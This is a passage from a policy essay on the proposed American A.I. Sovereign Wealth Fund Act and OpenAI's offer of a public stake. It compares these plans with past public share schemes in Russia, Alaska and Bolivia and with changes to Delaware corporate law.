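### How the Sanders bill would take half

Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The bill would create a tax that companies pay in shares. A developer with 1,000 issued shares would have to issue another 1,000 to the Treasury, which would then hold half of the 2,000 shares. The stake of a founder with 300 shares would fall from 30% to 15%. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the value of each existing share would fall from $1 billion to $500 million.

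The U.S. Senate text overrides any limit in a company's charter on how many shares it can issue, and any need for shareholder approval. A company that handed over too few shares would owe a penalty in shares, calculated as if the target were 60%.

After the first payment, the matching-issue rule would give the Treasury a free share even for each share that staff get by exercising options, including options granted years before the law passed. Buying back shares wouldn't reduce the tax. Read literally, the bill would still require a developer that bought back 400 of its 1,000 shares to give the Treasury 1,000. The Treasury would then hold 62.5% of the shares, although the bill elsewhere sets the target at 50%.

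The Treasury must receive half of each class of shares, including the special classes that founders and trusts use to keep control. Anthropic would have to issue the Treasury a copy of its founders' controlling share and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's share. If each original share and its copy split their power equally, the Treasury would have exactly half of the general votes and could deadlock the election of most directors. The OpenAI Foundation would have to share its exclusive right to appoint OpenAI's board.

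### Which companies would the bill cover?

Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the bill targets the country's largest AI companies. The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The requirement applies in full above that threshold, so a company that took in $201 million would have to issue as many shares as it already had.

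A company with other businesses would have to split off its AI business within 90 days of the law's enactment. A company founded later would have 90 days from the day it met the definition. The drafting is unclear for an existing small company that passes $200 million in, say, 2029, because its deadline would have passed before the rule applied to it.

The separated AI company couldn't own other businesses, lend to them, or form joint ventures or share directors with them. The ban on shared directors would end the overlap between the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's business. The bill also forbids any entity that runs another kind of business from holding an AI company. Taken literally, this would force Microsoft to sell its OpenAI shares, and Amazon its Anthropic shares, within three months.

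### Two ways to move value out of reach

The bill counts only company stock and partnership interests as equity, so the Treasury gets no part of a company's debt or of contracts that pay investors a share of revenue. If a developer worth $1 trillion gave its existing shareholders $800 billion of its own bonds before the tax was due, its shares would then be worth $200 billion, and the Treasury's half would be worth $100 billion instead of $500 billion.

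Tax authorities can sometimes treat debt that behaves like shares as shares, and the bill lets the Treasury write further rules, so a blatant attempt to disguise shares as debt might fail. Genuine loans and revenue contracts would be harder to stop. The company would have a strong reason to raise money that way, because it would have to give the Treasury a share for every new one it issued. Investors in those contracts would be paid before the public, whose 50% would apply only to what was left.

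The forced separation could also let Alphabet's shareholders gain from underpriced licences. They would own all of Google's search business but only half of its AI business. If the AI business undercharged the search business by $10 billion a year, they would lose $5 billion through the AI business and gain $10 billion through the search business. The public's representatives on the AI company's board could object, but only if they recognised that the price was too low.

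### From $7 trillion to $1,000 each

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and says that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 per resident, but it is less clear where the cash would come from.

If the Treasury owned half of every company, a $7 trillion fund would require companies worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic, at their November valuations, would supply only about $1.3 trillion of the fund. Most of the rest would have to come from chipmakers, data centres and the AI businesses of large technology companies.

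These companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion, because other shareholders would receive as much as the public. That is far more than they pay now. Even NVIDIA paid out less than 1% of its profit in its last full financial year. Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 in internal documents, and that xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025.

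The fund could sell shares to cover the difference. Under the bill, no payment to citizens can require a sale, but the bill does not expressly forbid one. If the companies paid no dividends and the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. Each sale would also reduce the public's influence over the companies.

Congress would have to pass a separate spending law before any money could leave the fund, because the bill only "authorizes" Congress to take 5% of the fund's value each year. Congress could spend that money on health care, education or housing instead of cheques to citizens. A citizen who received nothing would therefore have no claim to enforce in court.

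Sanders's office also says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would not lose any invested money. But the public's fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value.

### Who would control the public's votes?

A new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would cast the fund's votes and place as many representatives on each company's board as those votes allowed. It would be required to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not to pay citizens an income.

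The commission's board representatives could pursue these goals even if doing so reduced the company's profits, and nobody could sue them for it. This freedom would be valuable if they needed to delay a dangerous AI system. But they could also turn down a profitable, harmless product or refuse to pay a dividend, and citizens would have no remedy.

The President would appoint all seven commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. At most four could belong to the same party. Commissioners and their spouses couldn't own shares in AI companies, and former commissioners would have to wait five years before working for one. These rules deal well with personal financial interests, but less well with loyalty to the politicians who chose the candidates.

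Under the bill, the President could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld the same wording for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935, but this protection has become much less reliable. In 2025 the Court let Trump keep commissioners with similar protection out of office while they challenged their dismissals. Without this protection, a president could dismiss any commissioner who voted against a favoured company and, through the remaining commissioners, influence half the votes in every large AI company in the country.

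### A winner that doesn't exist yet

A stake in today's leading developers pays little if a newcomer overtakes them. Suppose five developers are worth $1 trillion each. A sixth, founded in 2030, lists on the stock market in 2033 at $1 trillion, when the other five are still worth that much each. By 2040, the sixth is worth $20 trillion and the others $0.2 trillion each.

The result for the public depends heavily on whether its claim extends to the sixth company. The table ignores dividends and any later dilution.

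| What the public receives | Its stake in the sixth company | Value of all its shares in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the first five, never sold | None | $50 billion |
| 5% of the first five, with some shares exchanged for the sixth company's when it lists | 4.2% | $875 billion |
| 5% of all six | 5% | $1,050 billion |
| 50% of all six | 50% | $10,500 billion |

In the second row, the fund starts with $250 billion of shares and sells a sixth of them to buy $41.7 billion of the new company. It needs only a rule that it must hold the same percentage of every large developer. Ordinary contributions to Trump Accounts work similarly, because they go into funds that track broad American share indexes. But a fund that buys a company's shares when it lists misses any earlier gain. If the sixth company had listed at $15 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the same rule would have left the public with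 only about $260 billion.

Under OpenAI's offer, the public would get a stake in new developers only if the fund can trade its shares or each new developer also agrees to give 5%. A company that has just taken the lead has little reason to agree. A developer is more likely to agree while it is small and 5% of its shares are worth little, which is also why companies are asked to sign the Windfall Clause early.

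The Sanders bill automatically covers new companies once they take in $200 million a year. It also makes it harder for an American developer to avoid the bill by merging with a foreign company and moving its legal home abroad. But if the sixth company had been Chinese from the start, the Treasury would struggle to make it issue shares, even if American law required it.

### Would investors still pay for new companies?

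Suppose an investor can put $1 billion into a startup that has a 10% chance of making the investment worth $15 billion and will otherwise fail. The investment is worth $1.5 billion on average, so it is attractive. If a successful startup must give half its shares to the Treasury, the average falls to $0.75 billion, and the investor does not invest. If it must give 5%, the average is still about $1.43 billion, and the investment goes ahead.

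Sanders's office calls the tax "one-time", but the bill would also tax later share issues and later companies. A truly one-time tax on existing companies would do less damage, because investors have already spent the money, though some would fear a second tax. But the provisions covering later shares and companies protect the public from dilution and from missing the next successful company, so Congress couldn't remove them without making the public's stake less secure.

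A lower rate would ease this conflict because it would discourage fewer founders from starting the sixth company in the example. There, a permanent 5% of every developer is worth a tenth as much as 50%, but 21 times as much as 5% of today's leaders alone. Whether a plan covers newcomers may therefore affect the public's return more than whether it takes 5% or 10%.

### What the government got from Intel

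The US government has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it converted $8.9 billion in federal funding into a 9.9% stake, at $20.47 a share. The funding included grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chip production. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

Axios reports that Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, in a year when other chip stocks also did well. If that increase is measured from the price the government paid, its stake was worth about $44 billion, or roughly $130 per resident. That is close to the value of OpenAI's 5% offer in March. But residents have no claim to the Intel money, because the shares belong to the government, not to a fund with a duty to pay them.

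The government also got a warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share within five years. It can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. If Intel's shares were then trading at $100, the government could buy them for $80 below the market price, at the other shareholders' expense. The warrant therefore works as a penalty for selling the factories. If Intel keeps them until the warrant expires in 2030, the government receives nothing from it, however well Intel does. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant, by contrast, depends on the company's success.

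Intel is a precedent for how quickly a government can take shares, but it doesn't solve the legal problem for AI developers. The administration converted grants that were backed by a law, whereas OpenAI would be giving shares for nothing, and no existing law sets up a fund to hold them. Government stakes in companies have nevertheless become common. Lichtenberg cites an estimate from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration holds stakes in about 20 private companies.

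### Can a government regulate companies it partly owns?

A government that owns part of a developer may hesitate to restrict it. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request six days before the news of its 5% offer. Axios points out that a government with a stake would have a financial interest in such decisions. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected more broadly to the Sanders plan, warning that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of corporate and government power.

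The larger the public stake, the more the public fund loses when regulation lowers a developer's value. Suppose a regulator can stop a developer from overcharging its customers, which would save them $300 billion but lower the company's value by $200 billion. With a 5% stake, the fund loses $10 billion, or $29 a resident. With a 50% stake, it loses $100 billion, or $292 a resident. Residents as a whole gain more than that from lower prices, but the loss appears in one published figure while the savings are spread across many small purchases, so a politician might reasonably fear being blamed for the loss.

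A public stake in today's leading AI companies gives the government a reason to favor them, because the public fund loses money if a newcomer in which it owns nothing takes their customers. One reply is that the government already gains when companies do well, since it takes 21% of their profits in federal corporate tax, and that another 5% adds comparatively little. But the tax applies to every profitable company, so it gives the government no reason to prefer one over another. Taking the same percentage stake in newcomers would reduce the bias toward today's leaders and improve the public's return.

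Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have an incentive to ensure AI companies never fail. The bill partly addresses this by banning the use of the fund's money to rescue an insolvent company, but Congress could still use other money, and an agency could still help a company through generous contracts. The bill also bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors and requires it to publish those votes every quarter. Publication would expose an improper vote, but not a private call between an official and a chief executive.

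Some investors doubt that the public would gain much from OpenAI's offer. They told Axios that it looked like a publicity stunt, and one who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favour with the administration. A developer could well decide that friendlier regulation was worth giving up $42.6 billion of shares.

### Taxes and public AI instead

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responded to OpenAI's offer by urging the government to tax AI companies instead. A tax on profits raises cash without a board having to declare a dividend. It also covers every profitable newcomer and leaves the government with no shares whose value it would want to protect. But it raises nothing from a company that makes losses or moves its profits abroad, even though shares in that company may already be valuable. A developer that gained influence over Congress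 might also find it easier to get the tax rate cut than to get the public's shares cancelled.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued that governments should instead build AI models as a public service. Swiss public universities released such a model, Apertus, in 2025. A public model would let people use AI without depending on a private developer, but it wouldn't give them a share of private developers' profits. It would also have to remain good enough to compete, and if private models became much better, the public would own an outdated one.

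## What happened when governments gave citizens shares or held shares for them?

Governments gave citizens shares in large companies or held assets on their behalf long before the proposals of 2026. Russia gave people vouchers they could exchange for shares, and the US Congress gave Alaska Natives shares that they couldn't sell. Bolivia put its citizens' shares into a collective fund, and Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a fund that pays residents a yearly dividend. How much people received depended on who could sell shares, vote, dilute the public's claim and change the rules.

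### Russia's vouchers

Between October 1992 and January 1993, about 146 million Russians, including children, collected a privatisation voucher from the state savings bank for 25 roubles, or about 5 US cents. *Privatizing Russia* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) explains how a voucher became a share. It is partly an insider's account, because Boycko worked at the Russian Privatization Center.

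A state factory first became a company wholly owned by the government. Its managers and workers then chose how large a block of shares to take for themselves on special terms. The company next auctioned another block, usually about a fifth of its shares, in its home city, and bidders could use only vouchers. The average company auctioned about 11,000 shares and received about 5,300 vouchers, so each voucher bought roughly two shares.

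In 78% of the companies that had registered by July 1993, the workforce chose the option that let managers and workers buy 51% of the voting shares. The price was 1.7 times the July 1992 book value of the assets, but prices rose by more than 1,000% that year, so the shares were nearly free. Everyone else could bid only for a minority stake in these companies.

Bidders put very little value on those stakes. Boycko and colleagues calculate that the auction prices implied a value of $5 billion to $10 billion for all of Russian industry, about as much as one large American company. ZIL, a truck maker with 103,000 employees, was worth about $16 million. At the lower estimate, each Russian's equal share would have been worth about $34. The sample left out the most valuable natural resource companies, but outsiders also probably didn't expect insiders to share the profits. Some managers tried to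 keep other bidders away. Managers of the Hotel Minsk in central Moscow disguised its name before the auction, presumably to buy the shares cheaply themselves, but this didn't keep the price down.

### Selling and pooling the vouchers

People could sell their vouchers immediately. The World Bank's study of the programme gives several reasons for allowing this: poor people could raise cash, a black market would have appeared anyway, and large investors could build up stakes big enough to influence managers.

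Many Russians sold their vouchers. The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher* reports a survey of 1,201 people taken before the vouchers expired in June 1994.

| What people did with their voucher | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Sold it | 30% |
| Put it into an investment fund | 28% |
| Bought shares in their own employer | 10% |
| Bought shares in another company | 8% |
| Gave it away | 12% |
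| Had no plans to use it | 12% |

A voucher sold for as little as 3,600 roubles in the summer of 1993 and as much as 42,000 in March 1994. Inflation explains part of the gap, but people who sold early because they needed money still did badly.

Pooling the vouchers didn't give the public much power either. According to *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*, about 500 active funds collected 23.2% of all vouchers but ended up with 5.7% of the shares in privatised companies. The funds had to buy at open auctions, where shares cost far more than insiders paid. *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, a survey of 148 funds, found that they had little influence over companies that insiders controlled. Some funds were frauds. The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization* describes unlicensed funds that collapsed while their directors disappeared with the money.

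### How Yukos diluted its minority shareholders

Russians who kept their shares still depended on whoever controlled the company. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had hoped that rapid privatisation would revive the economy, but in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) they concluded that it is likely to lead to massive self-dealing by managers and controlling shareholders unless a country already has good ways to stop them.

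In a well-documented case, the oil company Yukos moved profits to itself from three oil producers in which workers and outside investors also owned shares. By the late 1990s it controlled all three, Yuganskneftegaz, Samaraneftegaz and Tomskneft, and bought their oil well below the market price. An underpriced licence to an affiliate would move profits in much the same way.

In March 1999 the three producers held meetings to approve large issues of new shares to little-known offshore companies, which would cut the outside investors' stakes by more than half. Some of those investors tried to vote against the plan, but a court had barred them from voting on the ground that they had broken competition law by acting together, and the plan passed. The best-known of them, the American Kenneth Dart, settled with Yukos at the end of that year.

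Yukos needed a majority of the votes and a court willing to silence the minority, but it didn't have to cancel anyone's shares. A top-up right would have protected the minority only if a court had enforced it.

### Shares that Alaska Natives can't sell

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 (ANCSA) settled Native claims to land across Alaska in return for about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. Congress put the land and money into new corporations owned by Alaska Natives, which included twelve regional corporations, about 200 village corporations and a thirteenth regional corporation for Natives who lived outside the state. Each person who enrolled in a region received 100 shares in its corporation.

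The original law barred shareholders from selling their shares until 1991, 20 years after it passed. As that date approached, Native leaders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and with them the land. They persuaded Congress to keep the ban until a corporation's own shareholders vote to lift it. No regional corporation's shareholders appear to have done so.

U.S. Congress' *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act Amendments of 1987* (1988) also blocked most ways of getting around the ban on selling shares. Holders can't pledge shares for a loan, promise to sell them later or sell the right to a declared dividend. Creditors can't seize the shares, even in bankruptcy. Holders can give shares to certain Native relatives, such as children, grandchildren, nieces and nephews, and a court can transfer them to another Native in a divorce. Anyone can inherit shares, but an heir who is neither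 a Native nor a descendant of one can't vote them.

The same law limits dilution. Shareholders must approve any new kind of share, and the corporation can't issue such shares to a group made up mainly of its directors, officers and employees while the sale bar lasts. If new shares could leave the original class with less than half of the votes, the board must warn shareholders at least 60 days before the vote. Holders of 10% of the original class can have their objections sent to shareholders, or get a list of shareholders and send the objections themselves. Facebook's gift of shares to insiders in 2005 would have broken these rules.

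### The price of a sale bar

People who can't sell their shares can't use the proceeds to pay for a house, a medical bill or a move to another city, or spread their risk by buying something else. There is also no market price to show whether the managers are doing well. A Reagan-era document in the Reagan Library objected that the original law had assured Alaska Natives they could sell for fair value after 1991. It argued that the new bill extended the ban on sales indefinitely and made the procedure for lifting it extremely complex.

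The U.S. Code's *Title 43—Public Lands* lets shareholders who vote to lift the bar and lose demand that the corporation buy their shares. The corporation has to pay only if shareholders approve this at the same time, so those who want to sell need votes from some who want to stay.

The sale bar kept the corporations in Native hands, but their financial results have been uneven. GAO's *Regional Alaska Native Corporations*, a 2012 report from Congress's auditor, found that the thirteenth corporation had been insolvent since 2007. The federal government had previously helped keep others solvent. In the 1980s, for example, a special tax rule let Native corporations sell their accumulated losses to profitable companies, which used them to reduce their taxes.

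The remaining twelve regional corporations later became large businesses. ANCSA Regional Association's *2017 ANCSA Economic Impact Report* (2019) puts their average yearly revenue over five years at $8.6 billion and their average profit at $215.6 million, or 2.5% of revenue. They paid out an average of about 111% of profit in dividends, scholarships and donations to Native charities. The Association says paying so much limits growth. One likely reason for the high payouts is that the shareholders, who elect the directors, can't sell their shares and have no other way to get cash from them.

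ANCSA also makes each of the twelve regional corporations share 70% of its revenue from timber and minerals with the others. A region without oil or valuable forests therefore gains when another region earns money from them. A similar rule for AI companies would share the gains from one very successful developer with people who had been given shares in a less successful one.

### Who gets shares when new people are born?

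The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act gave shares only to Natives who were alive on 18 December 1971. People born later could inherit shares, but those whose parents and grandparents were still alive might own none well into middle age.

The 1987 amendments let shareholders vote to give up to 100 shares to each Native born later. GAO found that shareholders of five of the 13 regional corporations had done so by 2012. Shareholders had reason to hesitate, because new shares can reduce the dividend on existing ones. If a corporation with 10,000 shareholders gives another 10,000 people as many shares as the existing shareholders hold, the dividend per share falls by half unless total payments rise.

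A corporation can make this easier by issuing shares that it cancels when the holder dies. Applied to a whole country, this would give everyone a stake that they couldn't leave to their children, and it could keep the number of shares roughly constant. The United States has about 3.6 million births and 3.1 million deaths a year, so if every resident held one share for life, births and deaths would increase the total by about 0.15% a year.

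### Bolivia's collective fund

In the mid-1990s, President Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada's government brought private investors into Bolivia's main state companies, including the oil, telephone and electricity companies. Each investor put new money into a company in return for half of its shares, instead of buying shares from the government. If a company was worth $100 million and an investor added $100 million, the investor owned half of a company worth $200 million, and the other half was still worth $100 million. Most of the shares that didn't go to investors went to Bolivians who were adults at the end of 1995.

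Two private pension managers held the shares in a collective fund and voted on the citizens' behalf, so citizens had no individual shares to sell. The fund's dividends were meant to pay for a yearly pension called the Bonosol, which these citizens qualified for at 65.

The first Bonosol, in 1997, was worth $248, roughly a quarter of Bolivia's average income per person. It went to more than 300,000 people, so it cost at least $74 million. The companies' dividends didn't cover this, so the pension managers had to borrow. Payments had started only weeks before a national election, and the next government suspended the Bonosol and later paid a smaller benefit of about $60 a year. Sánchez de Lozada restored the Bonosol after returning to office in 2002.

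The shares themselves survived both changes of government. Then in May 2006 President Evo Morales nationalised the oil and gas industry by a decree that transferred the citizens' shares in three companies, Chaco, Andina and Transredes, to the state oil company without payment. The government promised to replace the lost dividends so that the Bonosol could continue. It later also took over the citizens' shares in the telephone company Entel.

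In 2008 the government replaced the Bonosol with a larger pension, the Renta Dignidad, which paid people with no other pension 2,400 bolivianos a year (then about $320) from age 60. Most of the money came from taxes on oil and gas. Many people therefore received more cash after the government took their shares, but instead of a claim on companies they now had a benefit that any later government could change through ordinary legislation.

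### Alaska's protected fund and unprotected dividend

Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to create the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives at least 25% of the state's royalties and certain other mineral revenues. The state can invest the fund's principal but can't spend it unless voters amend the constitution again. Residents don't own shares in the fund or elect its managers.

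The constitution doesn't give the fund's income the same protection. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a dividend under an ordinary law. The formula described in the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* takes 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years and sets aside half of that for dividends. If Y is the fund's total income over those five years, the amount for residents is:

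0.5 × 0.21 × Y = 0.105Y

The formula pays out about 52.5% of average annual income, which the state divides equally among eligible residents. Newcomers who meet the residency rules also qualify, which reduces everyone else's payment. The legislature first tried to pay long-standing residents more, but the US Supreme Court ruled that this violated the right to equal protection.

In 2016 the formula produced an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends. Lower oil prices had left the state with a large budget deficit, and Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the amount to $695.65 million. Each eligible resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,000. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote, but it didn't.

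State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The constitution bans the state from reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance, with an exception for the Permanent Fund. It also sends the fund's income to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". The three argued that the dividend law provided otherwise, so the money should go to residents automatically and the governor couldn't veto it.

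In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the exception covers money going into the fund, not money coming out. The 1976 amendment let the legislature choose where to keep the income, but not promise it to residents in advance. The judges found no sign that the amendment's drafters or the voters had meant to give the legislature that power. The dividend therefore has to compete for money every year, like other state programs. Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* quotes a critic of the decision who complained that both the governor and the legislature could now ignore the law requiring the dividend.

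Lawmakers have since decided each year how much to pay. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first in 1982, although prices had more than tripled and the fund had grown to over $80 billion. The protection of the principal worked, but it didn't guarantee residents an income. Payments from the fund in the Sanders bill would similarly depend on lawmakers.

### Individual shares or one fund?

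| Question | Russian vouchers | Alaska Native shares | Bolivia's collective fund | Alaska Permanent Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could sell? | Anyone, immediately | Nobody, unless a corporation's shareholders lift the bar | Citizens couldn't | Managers can trade investments, but residents have nothing to sell |
| Who voted? | Mainly managers and workers | Native shareholders | Two pension managers, alongside the private investor | State-appointed managers |
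| Who could dilute the public's claim? | Whoever controlled the company | Shareholders, within limits set by Congress | A shareholder meeting in which the fund had just under half of the votes | New residents, who share the same dividend money |
| Who could change the rules? | The government, by law or decree | Congress, and shareholders on some matters | Each new government | Voters for the principal, the governor and legislature for the dividend |

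Shares that individuals own directly are harder to cancel all at once than shares that a manager holds for them. A government has to take them from millions of named owners, each of whom can see the loss and may be able to sue. In Bolivia, one decree was enough to transfer the shares because two managers held them for everyone. Boycko and colleagues write that Russia chose vouchers over large state-sponsored funds partly because of a similar danger, that such funds might become politicised.

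A government or a powerful company may not need to cancel individual shares to end broad public ownership, because many people may sell theirs. Suppose every adult receives shares in a developer and, as in the Russian poll, 30% of them sell immediately. If 5% of the remaining owners then sell each year, only about 25% of the original owners will still have shares after 20 years. The early sellers are likely to be the poorest, who would also have the fewest savings if AI later replaced their jobs.

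Small shareholders also find it hard to act together. If citizens own 10% of a company but only a fifth of them vote, they cast 2% of all possible votes. A single fund holding the same shares can cast the full 10%, pay for lawyers and negotiate a protective provision. But citizens then depend on the fund's managers and on whoever appoints them.

Banning sales addresses the first weakness of individual shares but not the second. To address both, a government could register each citizen as the owner of shares that can't be sold and have an independent trustee vote all the shares together. Dividends would go directly to the citizens, so a governor couldn't use a veto to redirect them to the state budget. A politician who wanted to take the shares would still have to remove millions of people from the register.

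This design would be expensive to run because someone would have to keep track of hundreds of millions of people, prevent fraud and decide what happens when an owner dies or emigrates. If one organisation kept the only register, it would also be a single target for tampering. Several institutions in different places could keep copies, which would make it harder to change the register secretly, but a court could still order a change.

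### How far do these cases apply to an AI company?

A ban on selling the public's shares in an AI developer would keep them in public hands but wouldn't protect their value, because the developer's engineers can join a rival and the company can license its models to an affiliate. An Alaska Native corporation, by contrast, would still own its land if all its managers resigned, and Bolivia's gas stayed in the ground whoever owned the companies. Yukos is a closer comparison, because insiders took value out of the companies even though the oil fields stayed where they were.

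Russia's programme also had unusual problems that a gift of AI shares might avoid. The companies had unreliable accounts, many had never sold anything in a competitive market, and the courts had little experience of shareholder disputes. A large American developer would have audited accounts, and Delaware judges have dealt with the unfair issuing of new shares for generations. These advantages would matter less if the developer became politically dominant.

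The amounts also differ, since a Russian voucher was worth less than $10 in the first half of 1993, while 5% of OpenAI was worth about $183 per US resident in November 2026. People would probably be more careful with $183, but it is small enough that many would still sell to pay a bill. If the developer's value later rose a hundredfold, each seller would have given up more than $18,000.

Alaska Natives could have lost ancestral land if they had lost control of the corporations that owned it. Few people would have such a reason to keep shares in an AI company. If the public could lift a ban on selling shares by majority vote, it might do so the first time the share price rose sharply. A ban meant to last until AI had transformed the economy would probably need a fixed term or a larger majority to lift it, though this would leave some people unable to sell when they badly needed the money.

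In all four cases, a government created the public's claim by law, and later governments could change it by law. If a private developer gave shares to the public through its charter or a trust, officials would not decide the dividend in each year's budget, so a cut like Alaska's in 2016 would be harder. But the public would have to watch the developer's board as well as the government. The board could keep the profits in the company without anyone having to veto a dividend, and its members might own a competing business, a risk Alaska's residents did not face with the Permanent Fund's managers.

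## Can issued shares survive a firm or government that can change the law?

A charter binds a company's directors and shareholders, but not the legislature that writes company law. A developer with enough influence could persuade a state to weaken the rules that protect minority shareholders. Officials could redirect the developer's profits while shareholders keep all their shares, or a government could ruin or seize the company. Shareholders of large companies have already faced these threats in Delaware, the American mortgage market and Russia.

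### How far can a state rewrite a charter?

In 1819 the US Supreme Court held that a corporate charter is a contract, which the Constitution forbids states to impair. States responded by reserving the power to change charters they granted from then on. Delaware's version (FindLaw, *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 394*) lets the legislature amend or repeal the state's company law "at the pleasure of the General Assembly" and makes each amendment part of every company's charter unless it plainly doesn't fit that company.

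This power is broad. South Carolina exempted a railway from tax and later taxed it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the tax in *Tomlinson v. Jessup* (1872) because the reserved power covered any change to the charter or even "its entire revocation". States can also use the power to help small shareholders, as Michigan did when the Court let it impose cumulative voting in a case reproduced by FindLaw.

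A state that repeals a company's charter can't simply take its property. When Massachusetts repealed a street railway's charter, the Supreme Court said in 1882 that the shareholders kept their interest in what the company owned. But a public fund could keep that interest and still lose a veto or the right to sue. Under Delaware's section 394, amendments may not remove a remedy for a liability the company or its officers have already incurred, but a later statute can change that rule.

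### Delaware's 2025 amendments

Founders who control an AI developer could license its models to their own affiliate for $10 billion a year instead of $50 billion. Until 2025, if a shareholder sued over such a deal, Delaware law normally required the founders to prove that it was fair. In a 2024 case about the dating-app company Match Group, Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that judges would defer to such a deal only if both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders had approved it.

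In March 2025 Delaware changed this with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). A Delaware judge had cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla the year before, and Musk had moved Tesla and SpaceX to other states. WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer signs corporate law overhaul legislation* reports that work on the bill began shortly after Meta, Dropbox and the investment firm Pershing Square openly discussed leaving too. Lawyers drafted it in the offices of a firm that had represented Musk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The governor told residents that Delaware needed the bill to avoid introducing a retail sales tax.

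The Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026) sets out what changed.

| Question | Before SB 21 | Under SB 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose approval protects an ordinary deal with a controlling shareholder? | An independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders | Either one |
| How independent must the committee be? | Every member | The board must find every member independent, but if a judge disagrees about some, approval by a majority of the rest is enough |
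| Who counts as a controller without a majority of votes? | Anyone with actual control, with no fixed minimum | Someone with at least a third of the votes and management power, or a right to choose most of the board |
| What protects a squeeze-out? | Both approvals | Both approvals |

In the licence example, two directors could now approve the $10 billion price. If they knew the material facts and acted in good faith and without gross negligence, the fund couldn't win damages for breach of fiduciary duty, even if it proved the licence was worth $50 billion.

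SB 21 also covers deals made before it passed, unless someone had already sued by 17 February 2025. Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in the energy company Clearway, sued six weeks after the governor signed the bill. He alleged that Clearway had overpaid its majority shareholder for a wind-project asset in a $117 million deal, and argued that the legislature couldn't take away a claim that already existed. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. The judges reasoned that Rutledge could still sue, and that his expectation that the old standard of review would continue was probably not a property right. Even if it was, they said, the legislature had a legitimate purpose in changing the standard.

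A fund that discovers a suspicious deal therefore has a reason to sue quickly, before the law changes.

Supporters say the new rules are clearer, and Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signs SB21 Strengthening Delaware Corporate Law* (2025) presents them as a way to keep Delaware attractive to companies. Critics, including pension fund managers, saw them as a gift to controlling shareholders, according to Hals's *Delaware lawmakers approve corporate bill that critics call giveaway to billionaires*. The bill passed the Senate without opposition and the House by 32 votes to 7. A few large companies only had to talk about leaving a state that relies on their fees to get this result, and none had to dominate the economy.

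Judges have since used the new protection to dismiss a suit over dilution. Law360's *Del. Chancery Axes Student Loan Co. 'Unfair' Lender Deal Suit* describes "highly dilutive" borrowing by MPower Financing, a student lender and public benefit corporation, from its main lenders and shareholders. The deal will give two hedge funds control of the company.

A court can block a plan even after a committee approves it. In October 2026 a Delaware judge blocked a plan to preserve the founders' voting control of Cloudflare, an internet services company. Shareholders had shown a reasonable chance of proving that the special committee acted to appease the founders, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. Cloudflare is seeking an immediate appeal. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that a hearing on Meta's plan to create non-voting shares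 will follow in January.

A fund can replace much of the protection that Delaware's SB 21 removed by negotiating a charter term that requires its consent to deals with insiders. SB 21 changed how judges review these deals but didn't limit which votes a charter can require. The company could also reincorporate in a state with weaker rules. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies require a stake of up to 3% before a shareholder can sue on the company's behalf, which would block a citizen with one share but not a fund with 10%. The fund's veto should therefore also cover reincorporation in another state.

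### Redirecting the profits of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from American lenders and guarantee them. Congress created both companies, but private investors owned their shares when the housing market collapsed. In September 2008 a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), took control of them as conservator, which meant it ran them in place of their boards.

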